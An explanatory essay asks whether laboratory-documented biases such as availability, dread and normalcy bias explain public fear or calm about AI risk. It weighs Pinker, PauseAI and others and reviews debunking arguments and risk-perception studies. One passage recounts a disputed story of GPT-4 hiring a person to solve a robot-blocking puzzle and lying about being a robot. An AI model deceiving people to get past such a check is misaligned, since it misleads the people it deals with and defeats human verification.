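# Do laboratory biases explain public overreaction or underreaction to AI risk?

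## The two diagnoses and who makes them

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harms ranging from lost jobs and cyberattacks to, on some accounts, human extinction. People disagree about how large these risks are and whether the public is responding in proportion. Some commentators think the public is too frightened because films and dreadful images distort its judgment. Others think it is too calm because people expect life to go on as before, cannot feel how much worse a billion deaths are than a thousand, or trust that things will turn out well for them. Both groups offer a *bias diagnosis*, the claim that people hold a view because of a known error in human judgment. Psychologists described most of these errors through experiments unrelated to AI.

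In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic with a post that accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed the warning and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. He was referring to future systems, and GDN Online reported that he called the risk from existing models "low". People will wonder why so many were frightened if they find the 10% estimate absurd, or why so few acted if they find it credible.

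### The charge of overreaction

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker gave the fullest version of this charge in a 2018 essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He wrote that people are poor at assessing probabilities, especially small ones, so they imagine scenarios instead. If two scenarios are equally easy to imagine, people may judge them equally probable, and then they worry no more about a real hazard than about the plot of a science-fiction film. The more ways people can imagine things going wrong, the more likely they think it is that something will.

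Pinker extends the point to experts. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count how often civilization ends, so a stated probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 expresses the assessor's own confidence. He expects these estimates to be too high because of availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and negativity bias, the tendency to give bad things more weight than good ones. He also describes an incentive to sound grave, since people who foretell disaster look responsible while people who stay measured look complacent. This incentive could lead someone to overstate a risk in public even if their private judgment was sound.

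Pinker compares fear of annihilation by AI to the Y2K scare. Programmers had stored years as two digits, authorities warned that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium, and the world spent about a hundred billion dollars on repairs. Pinker says that countries and small businesses that had made no preparations had no problems either. His reasons for dismissing the AI threat concern the technology and its builders rather than psychological biases. He argues that evolution bundled intelligence with a drive to dominate in humans, but that a designed intelligence need not have that drive. He also does not believe that a badly chosen goal would lead to catastrophe, because that would require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control untested, and a machine that was brilliant but could not understand what they wanted. He uses biases only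 to explain why people believe what these arguments supposedly refute, and he acknowledges that "people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real."

Pinker has kept to this position. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stood by his description of most "doomer" scenarios as preposterous, and he followed it with a long essay in November. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes him calling numerical estimates of doom "moods with decimal points". Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, puts the odds of extinction between one in five and one in three, according to Pinker (2026) in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. Alexander's reply, *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), is mostly about AI capabilities. He says that Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI would get much more capable, and that each new generation of models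 proved him wrong, up to the internal OpenAI model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. That record damages Pinker's case that the danger is small, but it barely affects his psychological claim, because people can reach a belief through poor reasoning whether or not the belief is true.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made this charge to policymakers in July 2026. In an interview for Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, he dismissed as "complete nonsense" both the idea that AI will end humanity and the forecast that it will destroy half of American jobs. He urged officials not to restrict the technology over scenarios that have not materialized, and called the future they depict "science fiction". Huang considers it more dangerous to scare workers and companies away from AI, and when Axios asked whether he feared that the administration could overcorrect,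 he said yes.

Huang doesn't specify a mechanism. "Science fiction" might mean that films caused the fear, which is a claim about psychology, or only that the scenarios are false, which is a claim about AI. He also suggested that some companies talk about safety in the hope of regulations that favour them, an explanation that involves no error. The same suspicion applies to Huang, since Nvidia supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI, profits from rapid adoption, and has won approval to resume some chip exports to China. These interests don't make the companies' claims or Huang's false, but they are a reason to ask for evidence.

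A psychologist had put the diagnosis more bluntly in December 2017. *Irrational AI-nxiety*, published in Quillette, calls the worry about AI among very smart people such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk "a form of cognitive bias owed to our evolved psychology". It argues that early humans had good reason to fear strangers, so natural selection favoured wariness of any sign of an unfamiliar mind, and more wariness the more capable that mind seemed. The same reflex would explain why people imagine aliens as conquerors and ghosts as killers.

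One can think the alarm excessive without any of this. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, calls the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd and complains that the media rarely separate what Coxon could know from what he was guessing. Amanda Gefter, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), disputes an often-repeated story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on American television. In the story, GPT-4 could not solve a visual puzzle meant to keep robots out, so it hired a human to solve it and lied about being a robot. Gefter calls Harari's telling "wildly misleading". If she is right, the studio audience that gasped was reasoning normally from an inaccurate report.

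### The charge of underreaction

The investment writer Joe Wiggins (2026) begins *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?* by asking readers to suppose that a breakthrough has made nuclear power cheap and abundant, but with a 10% chance of killing all human life in the next 50 years. He thinks most people would hold off. Hubinger puts the risk from AI above 10% over a much shorter period, yet AI development is still moving fast.

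Wiggins explains the difference by the *affect heuristic*, the habit of judging a risk by the feelings it provokes. People associate the word "nuclear" with bombs and meltdowns, but they associate AI with a tool that makes the day a little easier. Strongly frightening images of AI may be limited to people who have recently watched *Terminator 2*. Even a high probability can leave people unmoved when the risk feels abstract and remote. He expects bland numbers to have little effect on public concern, but a long power cut or a serious data breach that people traced to AI might raise it a great deal.

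He explicitly leaves aside whether the estimates are reasonable, and he grants that some people are calm because they find the claims preposterous. This concession is important because the reader has to accept the 10% as fact in the thought experiment, but outside it the 10% is one researcher's opinion. If someone gives that opinion little weight, their calm needs no special explanation. The same applies to Axios's comparison with a Boeing safety chief who announces before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers would believe the safety chief. People who would be alarmed by that warning but are calm about AI show a failure of feeling only if they believe both numbers equally.

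*The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, gives a longer list of causes. It says most people first respond to the subject with ridicule, denial or disbelief. It blames normalcy bias, which it believes about 80% of people show in disasters. Some people do not seek shelter from a tornado, for example. Survivors of the attacks of 11 September 2001 waited six minutes on average before leaving the towers, and around 1,000 people first shut down computers and finished other office tasks. PauseAI also points to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when an idea clashes with their beliefs. This pushes them towards more comfortable explanations, such as that the scientists are paid by big technology companies or belong to a cult. PauseAI adds that nobody has ever seen an extinction, so no example comes to mind, and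 that fiction has taught audiences to expect the hero to win. It also says that large numbers have little emotional effect on people, although by its arithmetic a 1% chance of losing all 8 billion people should count for as much as the certain death of 80 million.

PauseAI says the correct explanation of the warnings is that "AI is in fact dangerous", and it uses psychology to explain why some people have not accepted this. Pinker's essay starts from the opposite premise and uses psychology to explain why people are worried. The disaster stories also need care, because we now know that the towers were going to fall. People who stay at their desks through a false alarm behave the same way, but nobody collects their stories.

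The diagnosis predates the current wave of AI. In a survey of cognitive biases, Yudkowsky (2008) suggested that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never been through one. In *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, Andrew Critch recalls drafting an overview in 2018 of biases he expected to impair assessments of AI risk. He chose ones that had held up when other researchers repeated the experiments, because many had not. A prospective coauthor had the passage removed, fearing that AI researchers would not know the research on biases. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a reply to Pinker's book, accuses Pinker himself of normalcy bias for his calm about biological weapons.

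People can also expect normality because of an argument. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make one in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but still count as "normal" in their sense, and they reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. A reader persuaded by them will look just as calm as a reader with normalcy bias.

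### Heuristics, biases and the five at issue

A *heuristic* is a mental shortcut in which a person answers a hard question by answering an easier one. People rely on heuristics because they usually work. A *bias* is a systematic error, which pushes judgments in the same direction rather than scattering them as carelessness would. A heuristic leads to bias when the easy question and the hard one have different answers.

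The *availability heuristic* is judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Fear of flying is the usual illustration, because most people can picture a plane crash from the news but few can picture last week's road deaths. Kluth (2026), in *We have met the enemy, and it's our risk perception*, treats this fear as irrational, citing a figure that scheduled flights are 1,200 times safer than car travel.

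A *dread risk* is a hazard that people feel is uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary. The airliner is an example here too, since passengers, unlike drivers, cannot steer, and a crash may kill everyone aboard at once. Dread fits awkwardly on the list because someone can mind one disaster that kills 200 people more than 200 accidents that kill one person each, without misjudging how likely either is.

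*Normalcy bias* is the tendency to assume that things will go on as before despite warnings. The Decision Lab's *Normalcy Bias* adds that people underestimate how likely a disaster is. Office workers who keep working when they hear a fire alarm may be showing this bias, or they may assume it is a drill because they have been through many.

*Scope insensitivity* means that the size of a harm hardly affects how people value it or feel about it. A newspaper reader may feel much the same about an earthquake that killed 20,000 people as about one that killed 2,000.

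*Optimism bias* is expecting better outcomes for oneself than the evidence supports. For example, a couple may know the divorce rate and still be sure that they won't divorce. PauseAI describes something close to this bias when it says that people believe they have "plot armor", the protection main characters have in a story.

Writers usually cite dread to argue that the public overreacts to AI risk, and normalcy bias, scope insensitivity and optimism bias to argue that it underreacts. Both sides cite availability. Pinker uses it to explain why estimates of doom run high, since doom is easy to picture, and PauseAI uses it to explain why people dismiss the risk, since nobody remembers an extinction. Both sides also cite fiction. Huang links the fear to science fiction, while PauseAI attributes the calm to happy endings. Because availability and fiction can each be used to explain either reaction,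 they can't predict which one will occur, at least until someone measures which images people carry around and how those images affect their judgments.

### Four meanings of "reaction"

Both camps say that the public reacts too much or too little, and the word "reaction" can refer to any of these:

- *Estimated probability*: how likely a person thinks the harm is.
- *Felt worry*: how much, and how often, the thought of it troubles that person.
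- *Support for policy*: which laws, bans or spending the person favours.
- *Personal action*: what the person does, from joining a protest to giving up chatbots.

A public can be high on one measure of concern and low on another. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 poll in which 53% of American adults thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, while most chatbot users in the same sample found the tools helpful. Pinker cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of those who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should therefore concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. If anything, expecting disaster made them less inclined to address its cause. Conversely, a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and accepts PauseAI's arithmetic may want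 very strict laws without worrying much.

Commentators often observe one of these reactions and draw conclusions about another. In *If AI could destroy us, why aren't we screaming?*, Oliver (2026) holds that people act as if the threat were not there. He cites his travels about London, where he sees people reading books and nobody setting their hair on fire. These observations are evidence of how people act, but they do not show what people believe, since a passenger who takes the 10% entirely seriously has no obvious way to act on it during the journey.

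The four main statements also concern different problems and different people. Pinker mainly criticizes probability estimates, and much of his criticism concerns scientists and writers more than the general public. Wiggins writes about how worried people feel. Huang fears hasty policy and workers who avoid AI. PauseAI treats disbelief and inaction as separate problems, and it includes politicians and AI researchers among the people who have them. Pinker and Wiggins could therefore both be right about the same person, who might overestimate the odds of extinction because doom is easy to imagine, but feel too little worry because a percentage is hard to imagine.

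## What a bias explanation has to show

A bias diagnosis is a claim about why people are worried or calm about AI. Pinker's or PauseAI's diagnosis could be right without settling how dangerous AI is, but it would still change how much weight we should give other people's worry or calm.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *debunking*. In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) describes it as inferring, from the fact that a person is biased about some claim, that we have reason to put less confidence in what that person reports about it. In his sense of the word, a biased person runs a real risk of error but can still be right.

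### Explaining a belief and refuting it

Many logic textbooks warn against judging a belief by where it came from, a mistake they call the *genetic fallacy*. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher of science, gives an example in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public, and the tobacco industry later used this to argue against bans in Western countries. The argument fails because we have overwhelming evidence that smoking is harmful, whoever banned it first.

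A bad origin does not even make a belief likely to be false, as Klement argues in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002). Someone who settles yes-or-no questions with a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers, will be right about half the time. We can infer that a belief is false from the way it arose only if the process behind it is "anti-reliable", meaning it produces false beliefs much more often than true ones. Klement thinks such processes are rare, and gives the example of a teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe.

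But Boudry believes the textbooks go too far. At a Ouija board séance, the cup spells out words although nobody feels they are pushing it. Psychologists explain this by tiny muscle movements that people make without noticing. The explanation doesn't prove there are no ghosts, but it removes the reason the séance seemed to give for believing in them. Boudry thinks the origin of a belief is irrelevant only when we have very strong independent evidence for it, as we do with smoking.

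Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, calls a discovery of this kind an *undermining defeater*, because it removes the support for a belief without supporting the opposite belief. A woman who learns that she fears AI only because of a film should drop the fear or look for better grounds. Her discovery gives no reason to doubt someone who reached the same conclusion by studying how AI systems behave. Kahane adds that debunking can work against both sides of a dispute. Pinker and PauseAI might both be right about the psychology, in which case neither the public's fear nor its calm would be much evidence about AI.

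### Worry as evidence

A widespread belief about AI risk can itself be evidence, apart from the arguments for it. A stranger who hears that a whole village avoids a bridge has reason to avoid it too, before anyone explains why. Klement describes this as reasoning from the existence of a belief to its best explanation, which may be that the belief is true. A critic can answer by offering a better explanation, which Klement says is not a fallacy. Attributing the belief to bias is an answer of this kind.

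Some invented numbers show how much the answer can achieve. Suppose that, before looking at public opinion, we put the chance that AI risk is serious at 10%. Suppose also that the public would worry with a chance of 0.7 if the risk were serious and 0.2 if it were not. Now imagine 1,000 possible worlds that fit these figures. The risk is serious in 100 of them, and the public worries in 70 of those. The risk is not serious in the other 900, and the public worries in 180 of those. If we find that the public is worried, we are in one of 250 worlds, and the risk is serious in 70 of them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

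(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.28

Widespread worry has therefore raised our estimate from 10% to 28%. Suppose a psychologist then persuades us that people are so prone to frightening images that they would worry with a chance of 0.6 even if the risk were not serious. The public now worries in 540 of the 900 safe worlds and 70 of the 100 serious ones, so our estimate falls to 70 out of 610, or about 11%. That removes nearly all of the increase but leaves us above the original 10%. Our estimate could fall below 10% only if people were more likely to worry when the risk was not serious than when it was, which is Klement's anti-reliable process.

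Bias can also make public calm weaker evidence about the risk. With the original figures, the public has a 0.3 chance of staying calm if the risk is serious and a 0.8 chance if it is not, so finding the public calm lowers our estimate of the chance that the risk is serious from 10% to 4%. If normalcy bias raises the chance of calm under a serious risk to 0.7, our estimate falls only to about 9%.

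| What we observe | Chance if the risk is serious | Chance if it is not | Our estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry, without bias | 0.7 | 0.2 | 28% |
| Worry, with bias | 0.7 | 0.6 | 11% |
| Worry that is likelier when the risk is not serious | 0.7 | 0.9 | 8% |
| Calm, without bias | 0.3 | 0.8 | 4% |
| Calm, with bias | 0.7 | 0.8 | 9% |
| Calm that is likelier when the risk is serious | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11% |

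The example favors the diagnosis of overreaction because it assumes the bias leaves the 0.7 unchanged. A bias that makes people worry about harmless technology would probably make them worry more about dangerous technology too. If it also raised the 0.7 to 0.9, our estimate would be 14% instead of 11%.

The starting figure has to come from somewhere else, such as arguments about the technology. Someone who starts at 50% rises to 78% on seeing the worry and falls back to 54% on learning about the bias, so they still think the risk is more likely serious than not. Someone who never treated public worry as evidence has no increase to reverse. Yeo argues similarly in *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics* that debunking a moral intuition affects only people who had given it a certain weight as evidence.

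### Five conditions

In *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, Egeland (2022) argues that debunking arguments generally have a simple and valid form, so whether one succeeds depends on the particular causal explanation it uses. An explanation that attributes people's views about AI risk to bias has to meet five conditions.

A bias explanation needs a *standard of correct judgment*, an answer or rule against which we can call a judgment too high or too low. *Debiasing Decisions* counts facts, statistics and logic among such standards. Suppose an experimenter shows people a film about hostile machines, and their average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe rises from 3% to 6%. The film has made the average more accurate if the right figure is 10%, but less accurate if it is 1%. Without a standard, the experiment shows only that the film influenced people. Expert estimates and scored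 forecasts could serve as standards, though people can dispute both. Logic sometimes provides a standard that requires no knowledge of AI. For example, it is a mistake to think AI is more likely to wipe out humanity than all possible causes combined, including AI.

A bias explanation has to show that the proposed bias really affects what people believe about AI risk. Freud traced belief in God to inherited guilt over a prehistoric crime in which a band of sons killed their father. Boudry says this story would damage religious belief if it were true, but few scientists take it seriously. Kahane complains that writers in parts of the humanities and social sciences often propose a surprising origin for a view, then treat the origin as established and the view as discredited. Someone could make the same mistake with the idea that people fear AI because their ancestors had reason to fear strangers.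 That idea may be true, but being plausible is not enough to establish it.

*The effect operates in judgments about AI.* Ballantyne borrows a case from the philosopher David Christensen. At a contest for young musicians, you feel sure that Kirsten played better than Aksel. The man beside you disagrees, and you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can reasonably discount his opinion. But Ballantyne adds that the father might be a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism. Fathers in general may still overrate their children, but you can no longer infer much about this one from that. Similarly, people who misjudge the danger of tornadoes may not make the same mistake about a tool they use at work every day, and an engineer who has tested AI models for years may remember *The Terminator* vividly without relying on it. Ballantyne suspects that we seldom look for such correcting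 influences in people who disagree with us.

*The effect is large enough to account for the attitude.* Almost every belief has some irrelevant cause in its history, but such a cause undermines the belief only if it leaves no room for causes that track the truth. Some writers have speculated that Karl Marx's theory of alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Kahane replies that the disease may only have drawn Marx's attention to something he had independent reasons to believe. Suppose people who have seen films about hostile machines put the chance of catastrophe at 22%, while similar people who haven't seen them put it at 20%. The films would explain only two of the 22 percentage points. Explanations of public calm can fail in the same way. Normalcy bias may explain why office workers took six minutes to leave a burning tower, but it would need to be much more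 persistent to explain years of political inaction.

Kumar and May (2019) argue in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* that many sweeping explanations face a dilemma: the factor they cite either is not a main basis for the belief or does not make the belief unjustified. Emotion probably affects most people's views of AI, but an emotional belief can be well founded. A film someone watched last night is a poor reason to fear AI, but it may account for very little of their fear.

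*The explanation must do better than its rivals.* Ballantyne points out that people can disagree because they have different evidence or different abilities, or because one of them has made a mistake. He also describes a habit of explaining people's behavior by their character and overlooking their situation. For example, a voter who has never written to a politician about AI may look complacent but not know what to ask for. To choose between explanations, we need cases where they predict different things. If films cause the fear, people who have watched them should be more afraid than similar people who haven't. If people are following experts, their fear should depend on which experts they trust.

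### Does disagreement reveal bias?

Kelly (2022), a philosopher at Princeton, gives a reason in *Bias* to expect both camps to keep accusing each other of bias. Kelly holds that bias typically involves a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, and to see such a departure, you need a view about what is correct. If other people's opinions keep falling on the same side of what you take to be the truth, they will look biased to you, and yours will look biased to them. According to a review in Public Discourse (2023), this happens even when both sides are equally rational and have the same evidence. Kelly compares this to religion, where a student who believes his religion's doctrines but refuses to say that people with incompatible beliefs are mistaken holds an unstable position.

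For example, 53% of American adults in a poll thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. A reader who is sure that the risk is negligible will think half the country is overreacting, while a reader who shares Hubinger's estimate will think a large minority is underreacting. Both are only comparing the poll with their own opinion, so they learn nothing about the respondents' psychology.

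Kelly's argument explains the accusations well, but it doesn't show that they are fair. People can be wrong in the same direction without being biased. *Bias*, a critical review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of a basketball referee who always gets a certain kind of foul wrong, equally often against each team. The referee is incompetent, but most of us would not call him biased. Kelly accepts that cases like repeated mistakes in long division seem to count against his account, but replies that he is trying to capture the theoretically important idea, even if this departs from ordinary usage in marginal cases.

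The review also points out that people once had good evidence that the sun went round the earth. They were wrong but not biased, because they had fitted their beliefs to the evidence. If that is the right norm, neither an AI catastrophe nor a century without one would prove whether the calm or the worried people had been biased.

Still, it can be rational to trust someone less because they say something you find implausible. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes two mathematical models in which a statement changes our view of the speaker as well as our view of the subject. In a simple version, a speaker who is equally likely to be reliable (always tells the truth) or unreliable (answers by tossing a coin) says that AI risk is serious. A listener who had put the chance of this at 10% would expect a reliable speaker to say it 10% of the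 time and an unreliable one 50% of the time, so their estimate of the chance that the speaker is reliable should fall from 50% to 17%. For a listener who had started at 90%, it should rise to 64%. The two listeners now disagree about the speaker, as Kelly would predict, though neither has made an error. But even the sceptical listener, who now has reason to doubt the speaker, should raise their estimate of the risk from 10% to 25%.

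Ignoring it would be what Ballantyne calls *dogmatic dismissal*. A person reasons that their own view is correct, so anyone who disagrees is mistaken. If the other person is informed and intelligent and has not just slipped up, the mistake must come from bias. Ballantyne objects that this reasoning would let us dismiss anybody, including people who know far more than we do. He allows a similar argument when the evidence is compelling, as it is against the Flat Earth Society, but the evidence is weaker in most of the disagreements we care about.

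Psychologists have found that people see bias in others more readily than in themselves, so Ballantyne thinks we should distrust the feeling that our opponents are biased and we are not. He compares us to a pilot flying a small plane above 10,000 feet. Lack of oxygen can impair her reasoning without her noticing, so she gains little by rechecking her fuel calculations and needs an oxygen detector instead. Similarly, someone who rereads their own arguments about AI and finds them convincing learns little about whether they are biased. Ballantyne concludes that we can dismiss our opponents as biased less often than we would like, and that we should hold some of our controversial beliefs with less confidence.

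The best replacement for the oxygen detector is evidence of bias that people on both sides can accept. In a book excerpt in Princeton Alumni Weekly, Kelly gives the example of Plato, who thought true courage was most likely to be found among philosophers. This answer is implausible and flatters Plato. Someone who agreed with him would not be put off by the implausibility, but could still see that he had an interest in the answer. Similarly, people who share Huang's view of AI can acknowledge his interest in selling chips.

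When neither side has independent evidence of this kind, Kelly's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks whether both should suspend judgment or become much less confident. Kelly replies that a person who is in fact unbiased will generally be in a stronger position to resist doubt. The reviewer answers with the example of a man who has a working compass in his head but no evidence that he has it. Blindfolded and spun around, he correctly points north, but he is no more rational than someone who makes a lucky guess. This objection is persuasive for AI. One camp may well have better judgment, but its members cannot appeal to that advantage until they have some way to check it. *In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly's reply to three other critics, acknowledges that the credibility of some of his claims depends on further empirical research.

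### Alexander's case against bias arguments

Alexander would go further and give up most of these accusations. In the 2019 Slate Star Codex post *Caution On Bias Arguments*, he says that anyone can find a bias to explain any position. People might support a moon colony because they grew up with science fiction, or oppose it because they prefer forests and grasslands. Accusers can also invent biases. He asks whether "hidebound Luddite-ism" is a real cause of opposition to technology or just another name for it. If it is just another name, it doesn't explain the opposition, but the accuser can still use it as an excuse not to listen.

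Alexander also doubts that we can tell which party in a dispute is more biased. Teachers have more at stake in teachers' pay than plumbers do, but they also know more about teaching. Jews had far more at stake than others when King Edward debated expelling them from England, and it would have been absurd to discount their opinions for that reason. The same problem arises with employees of AI companies, whose jobs give them both knowledge and a financial interest. Alexander expects us to praise the insight of insiders who agree with us and complain about the motives of those who don't.

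His last complaint is that a person accused of bias doesn't know what to do next. Someone who is told that an opinion may come from his upbringing examines it and finds that it still seems right. He can't tell whether to drop it, keep it and feel guilty, or accuse the other person in return.

Alexander makes exceptions. He thinks it is fair to mention a bias when this gives someone surprising information, for example that a drug's manufacturer ran the study that found it effective. The same is true when we can measure the bias or when a less biased source is available. He takes the concerns of trusted friends seriously, and he thinks looking for biases in ourselves is the most useful. He suspects that he is biased against communism because many communists he met were unpleasant to him, so he reads more communist books.

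These exceptions matter because his main argument works only against biases that people name without measuring. Being able to name a bias on each side doesn't mean that the two are equally strong. Availability might add one percentage point to the average person's estimate of AI risk while normalcy bias subtracts ten, or the reverse. Researchers would have to measure both to find out.

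## Laboratory evidence on vivid examples and dread

Psychologists began measuring availability in the early 1970s and dread a few years later. They mostly studied things they could count, such as words, names on a list and deaths, so they could check people's judgments against the correct answers. Pinker's explanation of alarm about AI draws on this research.

### Examples that come easily

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of words in English text. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people finding it much easier to think of words that start with a given letter than words that have it in third place. Paying people for accurate answers made no difference.

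Another of their experiments also measured memory. Participants listened to a list of 39 names, made up of 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Some then wrote down every name they could remember, averaging 12.3 of the very famous names and 8.4 of the less famous ones. Another 99 judged whether the list had contained more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the very famous names.

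These people may have relied on how many names they remembered or on how easily the names came to mind. Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) separated the two possibilities in *Ease of Retrieval as Information*. They asked people to describe either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive, and then to rate how assertive they were. Six examples are easy to recall, but twelve are hard. The people who described twelve had more evidence of their assertiveness, but they rated themselves as less assertive than those who described six. It seems they took the difficulty as a sign that they were not very assertive.

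This complicates Pinker's claim that the more ways people can imagine a disaster happening, the more likely it seems to them. Someone who struggles to list twelve ways AI could kill everyone might be calmer than someone who quickly thinks of three.

Tversky and Kahneman also suggested that people judge an event with no track record by trying to imagine a story that leads to it. If a convincing story comes easily, the event seems likely, and if no plausible story comes to mind, it seems impossible or nearly so. They thought many readers must have noticed that accidental nuclear war seemed more likely after a film that showed it vividly, but they did not test this. In the same article, they cited a geographer's finding that people on flood plains prepared for losses no larger than those of recent floods. Both uses of availability in the AI debate, to explain alarm and to explain calm, therefore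 go back to this article.

### Estimating causes of death

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) reports the most often cited experiment on fear and the news. It covered 41 causes of death in the United States, from smallpox, which killed nobody, to heart disease. In one version, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters saw pairs of causes and said which killed more people. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes.

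In another version, students estimated the number of deaths from each cause. The table gives some results from a group of 39 who had been told that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year. The averages are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few enormous guesses. The last column compares each estimate with the one the researchers would have expected for a cause that common, based on all the group's answers.

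| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate | Estimate divided by expected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 2.0 |
| Whooping cough | 15 | 171 | 0.7 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 1.8 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 2.1 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0.3 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 0.5 |

Lichtenstein and her colleagues found that people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, a pattern the researchers called the *primary bias*. People also gave higher estimates for some causes than for others that were about equally common, which the researchers called the *secondary bias*. They noticed that the causes with unusually high estimates tended to be sensational, such as homicide and tornadoes, while the ones with unusually low estimates were "quiet killers" such as diabetes.

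Later writers often misleadingly summarize this as "people overestimate dramatic risks". The students estimated fewer than half the true number of homicides, and overestimated homicide only relative to other causes of death of similar frequency. They also overestimated deaths from whooping cough about elevenfold, though few people would call it a dramatic way to die.

The researchers went through 184 days of a local Oregon newspaper to see where the secondary bias might come from. It reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common, and it reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic published a fuller study of newspaper coverage in 1979. *Charting Death*, a web project on the same subject, quotes their finding that newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases, and that the homicide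 articles tended to be more than twice as long. By Lichtenstein's figures, diseases killed about 92 times as many people as homicide.

The newspapers and the students seemed to make similar errors. The students may have learned theirs from the news, or editors and readers may both pay attention to drama for their own reasons. Lichtenstein's team also showed students 19 pairs that earlier participants had badly misjudged, explained how publicity and vivid memories could have misled those participants, and asked for better answers. About 54% of the new answers were closer to the truth, compared with 52% from students who had not received the explanation. Either the bias is very hard to correct, or publicity and vivid memories did not cause the errors.

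### Did the finding hold up?

In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) tested statistically whether people misjudge dramatic and undramatic causes of death differently, which Lichtenstein and her colleagues had not done. He used their data and data from two later studies, of 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. He ranked the causes by actual deaths, estimated deaths and media coverage, then checked whether the dramatic ones ranked too high.

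Dramatic causes of death ranked too high in media coverage in all three countries. A newer count, Media Bias Detector's *Death in the news*, compared deaths from fourteen risks with articles from major American publishers between 1999 and 2020, and also found far more coverage of sensational risks than of chronic illness. But Pachur found the bias in people's estimates only in the original American data. He used *Bayes factors*, which measure how many times better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The American data favored a bias towards dramatic causes by about 8 to 1. The German and Swiss data each favored no bias by about 5 to 1, and the three sets together favored no bias by about 7 to 1.

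This result seriously weakens a textbook finding but does not refute it. When Pachur added eight more sets of estimates from studies that had not measured media coverage, the evidence still leaned against a bias but became inconclusive. In one of these combined analyses, which used people's ratings of how dramatic each cause was, a small effect remained. Comparing ranks also misses errors that leave the order unchanged. Pachur says the media may still affect how worried people are, even if they do not distort estimates of how many people die.

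### What people rely on instead

Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, tested four explanations of how people estimate the frequency of risks if they don't copy the news. They turned each explanation into numerical predictions and compared these with the choices of German students, who had to say which of two causes of death, or which of two diseases, was more common.

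- *Recall*: people count the cases they remember among family, friends and acquaintances.
- *Fluency*: people go by how easily a risk comes to mind. The researchers measured this by how often newspapers mentioned it and, in a second study, by how quickly a student recognized its name.
- *Regressed frequency*: people have a roughly accurate sense of how common each risk is, but their estimates drift towards the average.
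- *Risk category*: people know only how common the general type is, such as diseases or accidents, and judge each risk by its type.

Recall and regressed frequency did best. Each came first in 5 of the 14 comparisons across two studies and tied in another, while fluency came first in 3. Fluency, the closest of the four to the idea that media images distort judgment, did well for types of cancer but poorly for infectious diseases.

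Regressed frequency can explain the primary bias without any vivid images. The researchers assumed that estimates move a tenth of the way towards the average:

estimate = actual number − 0.1 × (actual number − average number)

Suppose the average cause of death kills 10,000 people a year, and people's estimate for each cause is a tenth of the way from the true number to that average. They would estimate 1,090 deaths from a cause that kills 100, and 91,000 from one that kills 100,000. They would overestimate the rare cause and underestimate the common one even if neither had ever been in the news. Ordinary uncertainty produces this pattern in many kinds of estimates. For example, someone guessing how many people died of a disease that killed nobody can only be right or too high.

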